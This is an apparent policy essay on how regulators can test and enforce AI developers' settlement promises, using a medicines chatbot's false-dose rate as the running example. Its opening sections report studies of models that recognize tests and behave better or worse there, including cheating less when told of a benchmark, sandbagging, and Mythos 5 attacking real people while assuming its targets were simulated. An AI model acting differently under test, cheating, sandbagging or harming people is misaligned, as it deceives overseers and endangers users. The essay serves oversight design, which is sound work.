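The chatbot passes the test, but if it never suspects a test when real patients ask, it gives them false doses 4 percent of the time, twice what the promise allows. If its error rate is the same whether or not it suspects a test, then recognizing even every test question does no harm.

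Anthropic has tried to measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal state to review transcripts of Anthropic's tests, and a second model scored each transcript. The score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a regulator can't correct a test result for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

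In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with rates of 57 and 53 percent. The post covers only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but a drop like Fable 5.2's could let a system pass a test and still break the promise outside it.

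OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its performance, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

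This may help explain the Fable result, since the added line revealed both that there was a benchmark and what it measured. It also means a test can be unfair to the developer. For example, a tester posing as a parent might ask a chatbot for the maximum dose of a painkiller. The chatbot might mistake the question for a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, and decline to answer. The tester would then count an unnecessary refusal that a real parent might never have received.

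*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models with published weights. It finds that how well a model detects a test can be a poor indicator of how much it changes its behavior in response. A settlement should therefore require the tester to measure the change in behavior directly, for example by asking the same questions with and without signs of a test.

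How much it matters that a model can recognize a test depends on the promise. A model that recognizes a test still can't supply a dose it never learned, though it could search more carefully or decline more often. It can change its behavior more when the promise is not to flatter users or help with a crime. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that present themselves as safer than they are, and models that "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of their abilities. Sandbagging is the greater worry when the promise is that a model can't help make a poison, because a model that hides its ability looks safe.

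A settlement can count every failure in a test, whatever the model wrote about being tested. Otherwise, a developer might try to excuse a bad result by arguing that the model knew it was only a test. The strongest reason to reject this excuse comes from an incident in July 2026. During one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

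Researchers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning text it writes before answering. But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, so counts based on this text may be too low. This evidence may also get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

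One response is to leave a margin for error. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to minimize deception by models during tests (Apollo Research, 2026). If a company promises an error rate of at most 2 percent, and the tester thinks the rate in use could be double the measured one, the system should have to score 1 percent or lower to pass. But someone has to justify the factor of two, and the best justification is a measurement from real use.

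### Questions from real users

Patients' real questions look less like a test than questions a pharmacist invents. In June 2026 UK AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It is based on how real users ask this, in five languages and in both speech and text. A regulator could collect similar real questions about medicines from pharmacy helplines or from patients who agree to share their chats.

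OpenAI's method of continuing real conversations with a new model goes further, since it also keeps everything the user wrote earlier. But both approaches reproduce what people asked last year, and they only show how the chatbot answers during testing. Somebody has to look at the answers patients received to learn what it told them.

### Sampling real conversations

The regulator does not need to see the conversations itself. Suppose the medicines chatbot gave 100 million answers last month, about a million of them on doses. An independent tester could check them as follows:

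1. The developer's software gives every answer a random code and marks those that concern doses. The tester receives the list of codes and marks but no text. The developer can't change the list after that.
2. The tester draws 3,000 dose answers at random and sends the developer their codes.
3. At a secure site, software removes names, addresses and contact details. It displays each answer with only as much of the conversation as a pharmacist needs to judge it.
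4. Pharmacists who work for the tester grade the answers there. They can't copy anything or take it away.
5. The regulator receives totals, such as the number of false doses for adults and for children. The tester merges any group with fewer than five cases into a larger one, so that nobody can identify a patient from an unusual combination.
6. If a pharmacist finds a dangerous dose, the tester reports the code. The developer looks up the account and warns the user, and the tester never learns who it was.

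Suppose the pharmacists find 66 false doses, or 2.2 percent. A 2 percent limit allows only 60 when the count alone decides. If the tester's own 3,000 written questions had produced only 36, or 1.2 percent, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, because two samples with the same underlying rate would differ that much only about three times in a thousand.

The tester can then look for the cause by resubmitting the 3,000 real questions, with the earlier messages included, to the same version of the chatbot through the test account. If the error rate drops to about 1.2 percent, the service is treating that account differently. If it stays near 2.2 percent, the difference lies in the questions. Real questions may be harder, or the chatbot may recognize questions written for a test. Rewriting the real questions in the tidy style of the test would help separate these two explanations, but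 not completely, because tidy questions are also easier to understand.

One weak point is that the test relies on the developer's software to identify the answers about doses. If the tester reads 600 of the other 99 million answers and finds none about doses, the rule of three puts the share of those 99 million that the software missed below 0.5 percent. The software could still have missed up to 495,000 answers, almost half as many as it found. Reading 6,000 and finding none would lower that limit to about 50,000.

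The developer could also leave answers off the list. Volunteers can help expose this by giving the tester their own chats to compare with the list. If the developer had dropped 5 percent of all answers at random, checking 60 answers from different volunteers would reveal at least one omission about 95 percent of the time. If it had dropped only the answers with false doses, the tester would need far more volunteers.

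### The privacy cost

Even with these safeguards, strangers will read what 3,000 people asked about their health. Removing names doesn't make every conversation anonymous, because a rare disease and the name of a small town may identify someone. EU law gives extra protection to information about health, so the parties would need to establish a legal basis for the reading before they sign. Users should also know that strangers may read their conversations. Some may then stop asking embarrassing questions, which is a harm even if nobody leaks anything.

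Letting users opt out respects their wishes but can distort the result. Suppose the users who opt out ask 30 percent of the dose questions, and the chatbot gives them false doses 4 percent of the time because they tend to ask about less common drugs. If the rate for everyone else is 1.5 percent, the sample will show 1.5 percent, while the true rate for all users is 2.25 percent. The tester can partly correct for this if the developer reports how many opted-out questions concerned each type of drug, without sharing the questions themselves.

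If an AI grader inside the developer's system sorted the answers first, the pharmacists would have less to read. How often to sample is a matter of judgment. Two samples a year seem easier to defend than twelve for a promise about doses, while even one might be hard to justify for a promise about the tone of recipes.

### Other sources of evidence

Complaints come from real use and cost the regulator little. They can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test, but they are a poor measure of how common those failures are. If the chatbot answers a million dose questions a month and gets 2 percent wrong, it states 20,000 false doses. If one in a thousand of the patients who receive them notices and complains, the regulator receives 20 complaints. A rise to 40 could mean that errors had doubled, or that news coverage of the first 20 had led more patients to complain.

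The settlement can require the developer to report serious incidents within a few days, including those where someone noticed the error in time. Because the developer has a reason to classify cases as minor, the clause should define "serious" with examples. Even then, the developer can report only the incidents it learns about. A good report makes it possible to re-create the situation with other models, as AISI did when it studied its own incident and found similar behavior in models from other companies.

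Researchers can look for problems that neither the company nor the regulator has thought of. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest services, now including ChatGPT, to study systemic risks. A company can ask the authorities to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Private chats will be among the hardest data to obtain. Researchers choose their own subjects, so a regulator can't count on them to check a particular promise every year.

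Insiders may know about a deception that no outside test would reveal. Volkswagen had to maintain a whistleblower system, treat violations of US environmental law as serious, and report every year on the alerts it received. A chatbot settlement should also let employees go directly to the monitor, since a company deceiving its regulator may not handle alerts honestly. Whistleblowing works best against deliberate cheating, because somebody has to write the code that sends the tester to a different model. If the model has learned on its own to recognize tests, there may be no guilty engineer to come forward, but the people who run the company's internal tests may have noticed that the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use.

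## Are such promises kept, and when should a regulator refuse to settle?

A study of twelve major EU antitrust cases found that companies fully carried out about three quarters of the remedies, but fewer than half of the remedies fully achieved what the European Commission wanted. A regulator that refuses to settle, however, has to persuade a court to order something better, which can be hard, as New Mexico's case against Meta shows.

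### Twelve European cases

*Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* covers every non-cartel antitrust decision the Commission made from 2003 to 2022. The economic consultancy NERA, which worked on the study, counts 108 decisions, 63 of them with remedies. In the other 45, the Commission simply told a company to stop. The researchers picked twelve important cases, seven commitment decisions and five in which the Commission had imposed a remedy, and interviewed officials, the companies and others in the market.

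Some of the researchers summarize the results in *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* (Wolters Kluwer). They think the gap between carrying out remedies and achieving their aims suggests that officials did not always design them well. Remedies that only regulated conduct worked less well than asset sales or remedies with a structural element, such as a transfer of airport slots. Negotiated remedies had fewer and milder implementation problems than imposed ones. Most of the problems were in older cases, so the Commission seems to have improved.

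The percentages don't deserve much weight because they come from only twelve cases, and the researchers couldn't reach a firm conclusion about one of those cases. Interviews also can't reveal a breach that nobody noticed. The comparison between negotiated and imposed remedies is especially uncertain, because companies that refuse to settle may be the ones least willing to comply.

Differences in supervision may also explain part of the result. The Commission has not used a monitoring trustee for an imposed remedy since its 2004 decision against Microsoft, because an EU court ruled that it could not give a trustee its investigative powers and make the company pay for the trustee. Trustees have monitored about half of the negotiated remedies that only regulated conduct. A settlement can therefore provide monitoring that the Commission can't easily impose.

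Nobody appears to have done a similar study of FTC orders. The FTC has settled well over a hundred privacy and security cases, and at least five companies under such orders were later charged with breaking them: Google, LifeLock, Upromise, Facebook and Twitter. That count doesn't give a reliable failure rate because it leaves out undetected breaches, and Twitter's went undetected for years.

### Twitter's phone numbers

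In 2009 hackers twice gained administrative control of Twitter. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its security, and an order that became final in 2011 barred it from doing so again for twenty years. Twitter also had to set up a security program and have an outside firm assess it every two years for ten years.

From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter let advertisers target ads using phone numbers and email addresses that it had asked users to provide for account security. More than 140 million people supplied these details. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019, calling it inadvertent. In May 2022, the company agreed to pay $150 million and accept a stricter order. The penalty was about 3 percent of its 2021 revenue, or roughly a dollar for each person affected.

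The assessments missed the practice partly because they covered Twitter's security program, not whether Twitter told its users the truth. A security program can protect a phone number from hackers while the company's own advertising system uses it.

A direct test might have caught this much earlier. The tester would give Twitter a new phone number only for account security, then pose as an advertiser and check whether ads could be targeted to that number. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern University and Princeton used a similar method to show that Facebook was using security phone numbers for advertising.

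### The arguments for and against settling

The Meta cases give little support to the usual argument for settling, which is speed. The states sued Meta in October 2023 and settled 34 months later. New Mexico sued on its own in December 2023 and had a court's final orders after 32 months. Settling mainly saved time afterwards, because the deadlines in the states' settlement began to run the day after the judge signed it, whereas Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico ruling, according to PBS.

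A better argument for settling is that the parties can agree on details that a judge would struggle to design. The limits on how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult came from negotiations with technical experts on both sides. A company that helped choose a limit knows what meeting it requires, and can hardly claim later that the limit is impossible to meet.

In articles on commitment decisions, Wouter Wils, a longtime competition official at the European Commission, accepted that they can save time and effort but objected that they don't punish anyone and do less to clarify the law. Clarifying the law matters more for AI than for most industries, because so much of the law is untested. If a court ruled that a developer is liable for false doses given by its AI, every developer would have to take notice, whereas a settlement binds only the company that signs it.

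Settlements also get less scrutiny than contested orders. EU judges allow the Commission to accept concessions beyond what it could impose, and the judge in the states' case against Meta signed the agreement on the day she received it. Nobody in court had a reason to argue that a term was too weak to matter or too vague to test.

Finally, a company may offer to do what it already does or was about to do, as DeepSeek largely did with its training methods. Such a promise still has some value because it makes the practice harder to abandon, but a regulator shouldn't give up much in return.

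### What critics found in the Meta settlement

The privacy group EPIC makes this last objection to the states' 2026 settlement with Meta. According to its *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), many of the terms overlap with features Meta already claimed to offer teenagers. EPIC sees value in making those features compulsory and calls the new commitments an improvement. Its main complaint is that Meta may still use data about people's behavior to keep them on its apps. Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalized, but they have to switch it on.

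The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects more strongly, because Meta has to check the age of every user in the states that settled, including adults, to find the teenagers. The settlement doesn't limit how often Meta can mistake adults for teenagers, and EFF points out that those adults can only appeal.

EFF also quotes a phrase that considerably weakens the age ceilings. The ceilings apply to error rates "excluding method circumvention", so a teenager who tricks the check doesn't count as an error. Suppose 1,000 fifteen-year-olds take a face scan Meta bought from a specialist. The software mistakes 25 for adults, and another 150 get through by cheating, perhaps with drawn-on facial hair. Meta would meet its 3 percent ceiling even though 17.5 percent of the teenagers would have adult accounts.

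The settlement separately requires Meta to discourage cheating, limit repeated attempts and recheck suspicious accounts, but the clauses EFF quotes on this set no numerical standard. New York's rules are stricter, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They count inconclusive checks as errors and require platforms to detect cheating with 98 percent accuracy. A chatbot clause could have the same gap if it excluded answers to "adversarial" prompts without defining the term, because the developer could try to classify any embarrassing question as an attack.

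The provisions for checking compliance are better. The auditor may see raw data, internal documents and Meta's systems, far more than Guidehouse received under the housing settlement. But the auditing lasts only five years, while Meta's obligations last ten, so the states will need their own way to find out whether Meta is complying in the second half of the term.

Others defend the deal as a reasonable compromise. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer quoted in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), calls the terms "steps in the right direction" and warns against letting the pursuit of perfect terms get in the way of good ones. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) notes that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wants, and calls this one a "10-year experiment". If it is an experiment, the states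 should record how teenagers were using the apps before the new limits took effect, so that they have something to compare the results with.

### Terms that a legislature could not pass

Some of the promises in Meta's settlement with the states would probably be unconstitutional as laws. A federal appeals court blocked a California rule on hiding "like" counts from minors, and another court blocked a Virginia law limiting minors to an hour a day on social media. The settlement contains versions of both.

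Zweifel-Keegan argues that this is allowed because Meta agreed to the terms. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, replies that the agreement was hardly voluntary when Meta had warned that it could be liable for up to $1.4 trillion. He calls the deal "jawboning", or pressing a company to restrict speech that the government could not itself restrict. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for the National Rifle Association in a case about such pressure, in which a New York regulator had allegedly threatened financial companies that did business with the group.

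The two situations differ because New York's regulator was accused of threatening other companies to hurt the group, while the states sued Meta in open court over its own conduct. Kosseff's second point is harder to answer. Meta can give up its own rights in a settlement, but not the rights of its users, who had no part in the negotiations.

In EFF's example, users might lose access to information about abortion medication. The settlement defines inappropriate content partly by reference to Meta's own rules, and Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to remove such information. A state attorney general could now press Meta to apply that rule more strictly to teenagers. Using a company's own rules also complicates compliance checks, because the company can change its promise by rewriting the rules unless the settlement specifies which version applies.

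This objection applies much less to a limit on false doses than to a promise that a chatbot will be "balanced" about politicians, because false doses are factual errors in a product and regulators have long acted against misleading claims about medicines. A regulator shouldn't ask for a settlement term that it couldn't defend as a law, even if the company is willing to sign.

### What New Mexico won in court

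New Mexico stayed out of the states' settlement and took its own case against Meta to trial. In March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and awarded the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. In a second trial, a judge had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and, if so, what Meta should do about it.

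*Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New Mexico wanted a monitor, paid by Meta for at least five years, who could investigate the company's systems, take confidential reports from its employees and publish findings. The state also wanted an end to autoplay and infinite scroll for minors. Quartz reports that it sought a 99 percent detection rate for new images of child sexual abuse and a system that could confirm with 99 percent accuracy that young users were at least 13.

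Meta said that no company could meet the demands and that it might have to withdraw from the state. One of its compliance executives testified that a monitor would only slow down new safety features (Salvatore 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). Three months later, Meta accepted an independent auditor in its settlement with the other states, which gives reason to doubt its objection to a monitor.

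On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He granted some of the state's other requests and refused or weakened the rest.

| Subject | What New Mexico asked for | What the judge ordered | What the other states' settlement provides |
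|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | A monitor for at least five years | Meta's own reports, twice a year for five years | An independent auditor for five years |
| Age checks | 99% accuracy in confirming that users are at least 13 | Better tools, and an attempt at an under-13 model within two years | Ceilings on teenagers labeled as adults |
| Time limit for minors | 90 hours a month | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent allows more |
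| Autoplay for minors | A ban | No change | Teenagers can turn it off |

Biedscheid refused the monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure. He compared Meta to a factory that pollutes the air. He wrote that a monitor would normally measure known pollutants and report whether they were within set levels, but New Mexico wanted one who would also choose the pollutants and the levels. He also rejected the state's proposals for Meta's recommendation algorithms as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought they would probably violate free speech law.

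On age checks, the New Mexico judge was limited by a federal law on children's data and by having only one company in front of him. He therefore adopted measures that Meta had proposed, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". Going to trial doesn't guarantee more than the company was already willing to do. In *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial*, the 5Rights Foundation regrets that the other states gave up a crucial opportunity for court-ordered redesign, but the judge had refused to order much of the redesign New Mexico wanted.

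The 99 percent detection target became a promise of gradual improvement. Meta must report its current detection rate for new abuse images and improve it by at least 5 percent by the end of the five years. If the rate is 40 percent now, the target could be 42 percent or 45 percent, depending on whether "5 percent" means 5 percent of the current rate or 5 percentage points. The rate itself is also hard to measure, because it is the share of all such images that Meta finds, and nobody knows how many it misses. A tester would normally estimate it by hiding known examples among ordinary images, but very few organizations may lawfully hold this material.

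Unlike the other states, New Mexico won a requirement that Meta "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots, and stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations with minors. Meta had expressed surprise that people used its chatbots in ways it hadn't intended, but Biedscheid answered that such misuse was to be expected. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, told Gioino that he had hoped the national settlement would include the same ban.

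The order is hard to apply to a chatbot, however. It doesn't define "romantic", and it allows no errors from a system that answers unpredictably. If a tester posing as a 15-year-old gets one flirtatious reply in 5,000 conversations, Meta has arguably broken the order. A judge may well hesitate to punish Meta for that, and the order sets no other limit. The state could have proposed a test, a set of graded examples and a maximum error rate.

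The trial produced a public record of the evidence, which settlements rarely do. The judgment quotes a 2019 internal Meta document reporting that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Meta's compliance reports will also go into the public court file. Italy's decision on DeepSeek, by contrast, contains no figure for how often the company's chatbot was wrong.

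### Remedies that need less watching

A regulator can avoid some of the difficulty of checking a promise by choosing a different remedy. Fines are the simplest, because the regulator only has to confirm that the company paid. They suit conduct that is over and easy to prove, such as advertising a false accuracy rate or hiding test results from customers.

Fines have to be large enough to matter. Meta's $942 million bill from the two New Mexico trials was less than six days of its 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. The $25 billion that another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in the separate privacy case is about five months' profit. That judge wrote that the state was entitled to nearly $220 billion, according to Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026). Even a fine of that size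 lets the company decide what to change, so it can't by itself replace a limit on false doses.

Banning a use works well when the harm comes from one feature that people can do without. Rite Aid's five-year ban on facial recognition is an example. A regulator worried about sexualized conversations with minors could require a company to remove its companion characters from minors' accounts, instead of accepting a promise about what the characters will write. An inspector could then check whether the characters are there, without judging their messages. Such a ban still depends on the company knowing who is a minor, and it takes the feature away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly.

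Deleting a model suits cases where the company had no right to build it. The best-known example is Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. The company had also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and any facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos, then confirm this to the FTC in a sworn statement.

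Deleting a model takes away what the company gained from it, and only has to be done once. But an inspector can't prove that no copy survives, and the company could train a new model on the old one's outputs before deleting it. Deletion comes too late if the weights have already been published. It is also a poor remedy for hallucinations, since the replacement will probably hallucinate too. It makes more sense when a company trained a model on medical records it had promised not to use.

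Structural separation means splitting a business so that it no longer has a reason to misbehave. Suppose the owner of an online pharmacy also runs a chatbot that recommends medicines. A regulator could demand a promise that the chatbot will treat all pharmacies equally, and could then test thousands of its recommendations every year. If the owner had to sell the chatbot or the pharmacy, most of that testing would be unnecessary.

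The EU study found that structural remedies worked better and, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, recommends considering them more often. The evidence may not carry over to AI, because all six purely structural commitments in the study were in energy markets, where a company can sell a power plant or a network. Courts can also be reluctant to order a sale, as when the judge in the US Google search case declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Separation only removes a conflict of interest, so an independent chatbot would invent doses just as often.

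Giving false doses is therefore one of the behaviors that none of these remedies handles as well as a measured limit. A regulator could ban the chatbot from discussing doses at all, which would be easy to check, but patients would lose the correct answers along with the false ones. A measured limit is worth the trouble because the service is useful and the errors can be counted.

### When to refuse

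A regulator should compare the company's offer with what a court would probably order. It should refuse an offer that only repeats the law or describes what the company already does, unless the regulator gives up very little in return. It should also refuse if the company won't agree to a test, a baseline and access for whoever does the checking, because a company that expects to keep its promise loses little by agreeing to these.

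An earlier breach is another good reason to go to court, or at least to insist on an admission and much closer checking. Twitter misled users for six years while under an FTC order, so the FTC had no reason to rely on the company's assurances a second time.

The regulator may also want a ruling that applies beyond one company. If ten developers sell chatbots that give dangerous advice, taking one strong case to judgment could do more than ten separate settlements. But the regulator may lose, and a bad ruling would help all ten developers. Seeking a judgment makes sense when the evidence is strong and officials can tell the judge exactly what they want measured.

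DeepSeek's case did not meet that standard, and better warnings were enough to resolve it, so refusing to settle would have achieved little. But the Italian authority should have asked for a figure in the promise about hallucinations or left the promise out, because including it suggested that someone could check it.

A regulator can settle part of a case and pursue the rest, as the European Commission did with AliExpress. It could settle with the medicines chatbot's developer over the chatbot's warnings and continue the case over its false doses until the developer offers a testable limit.
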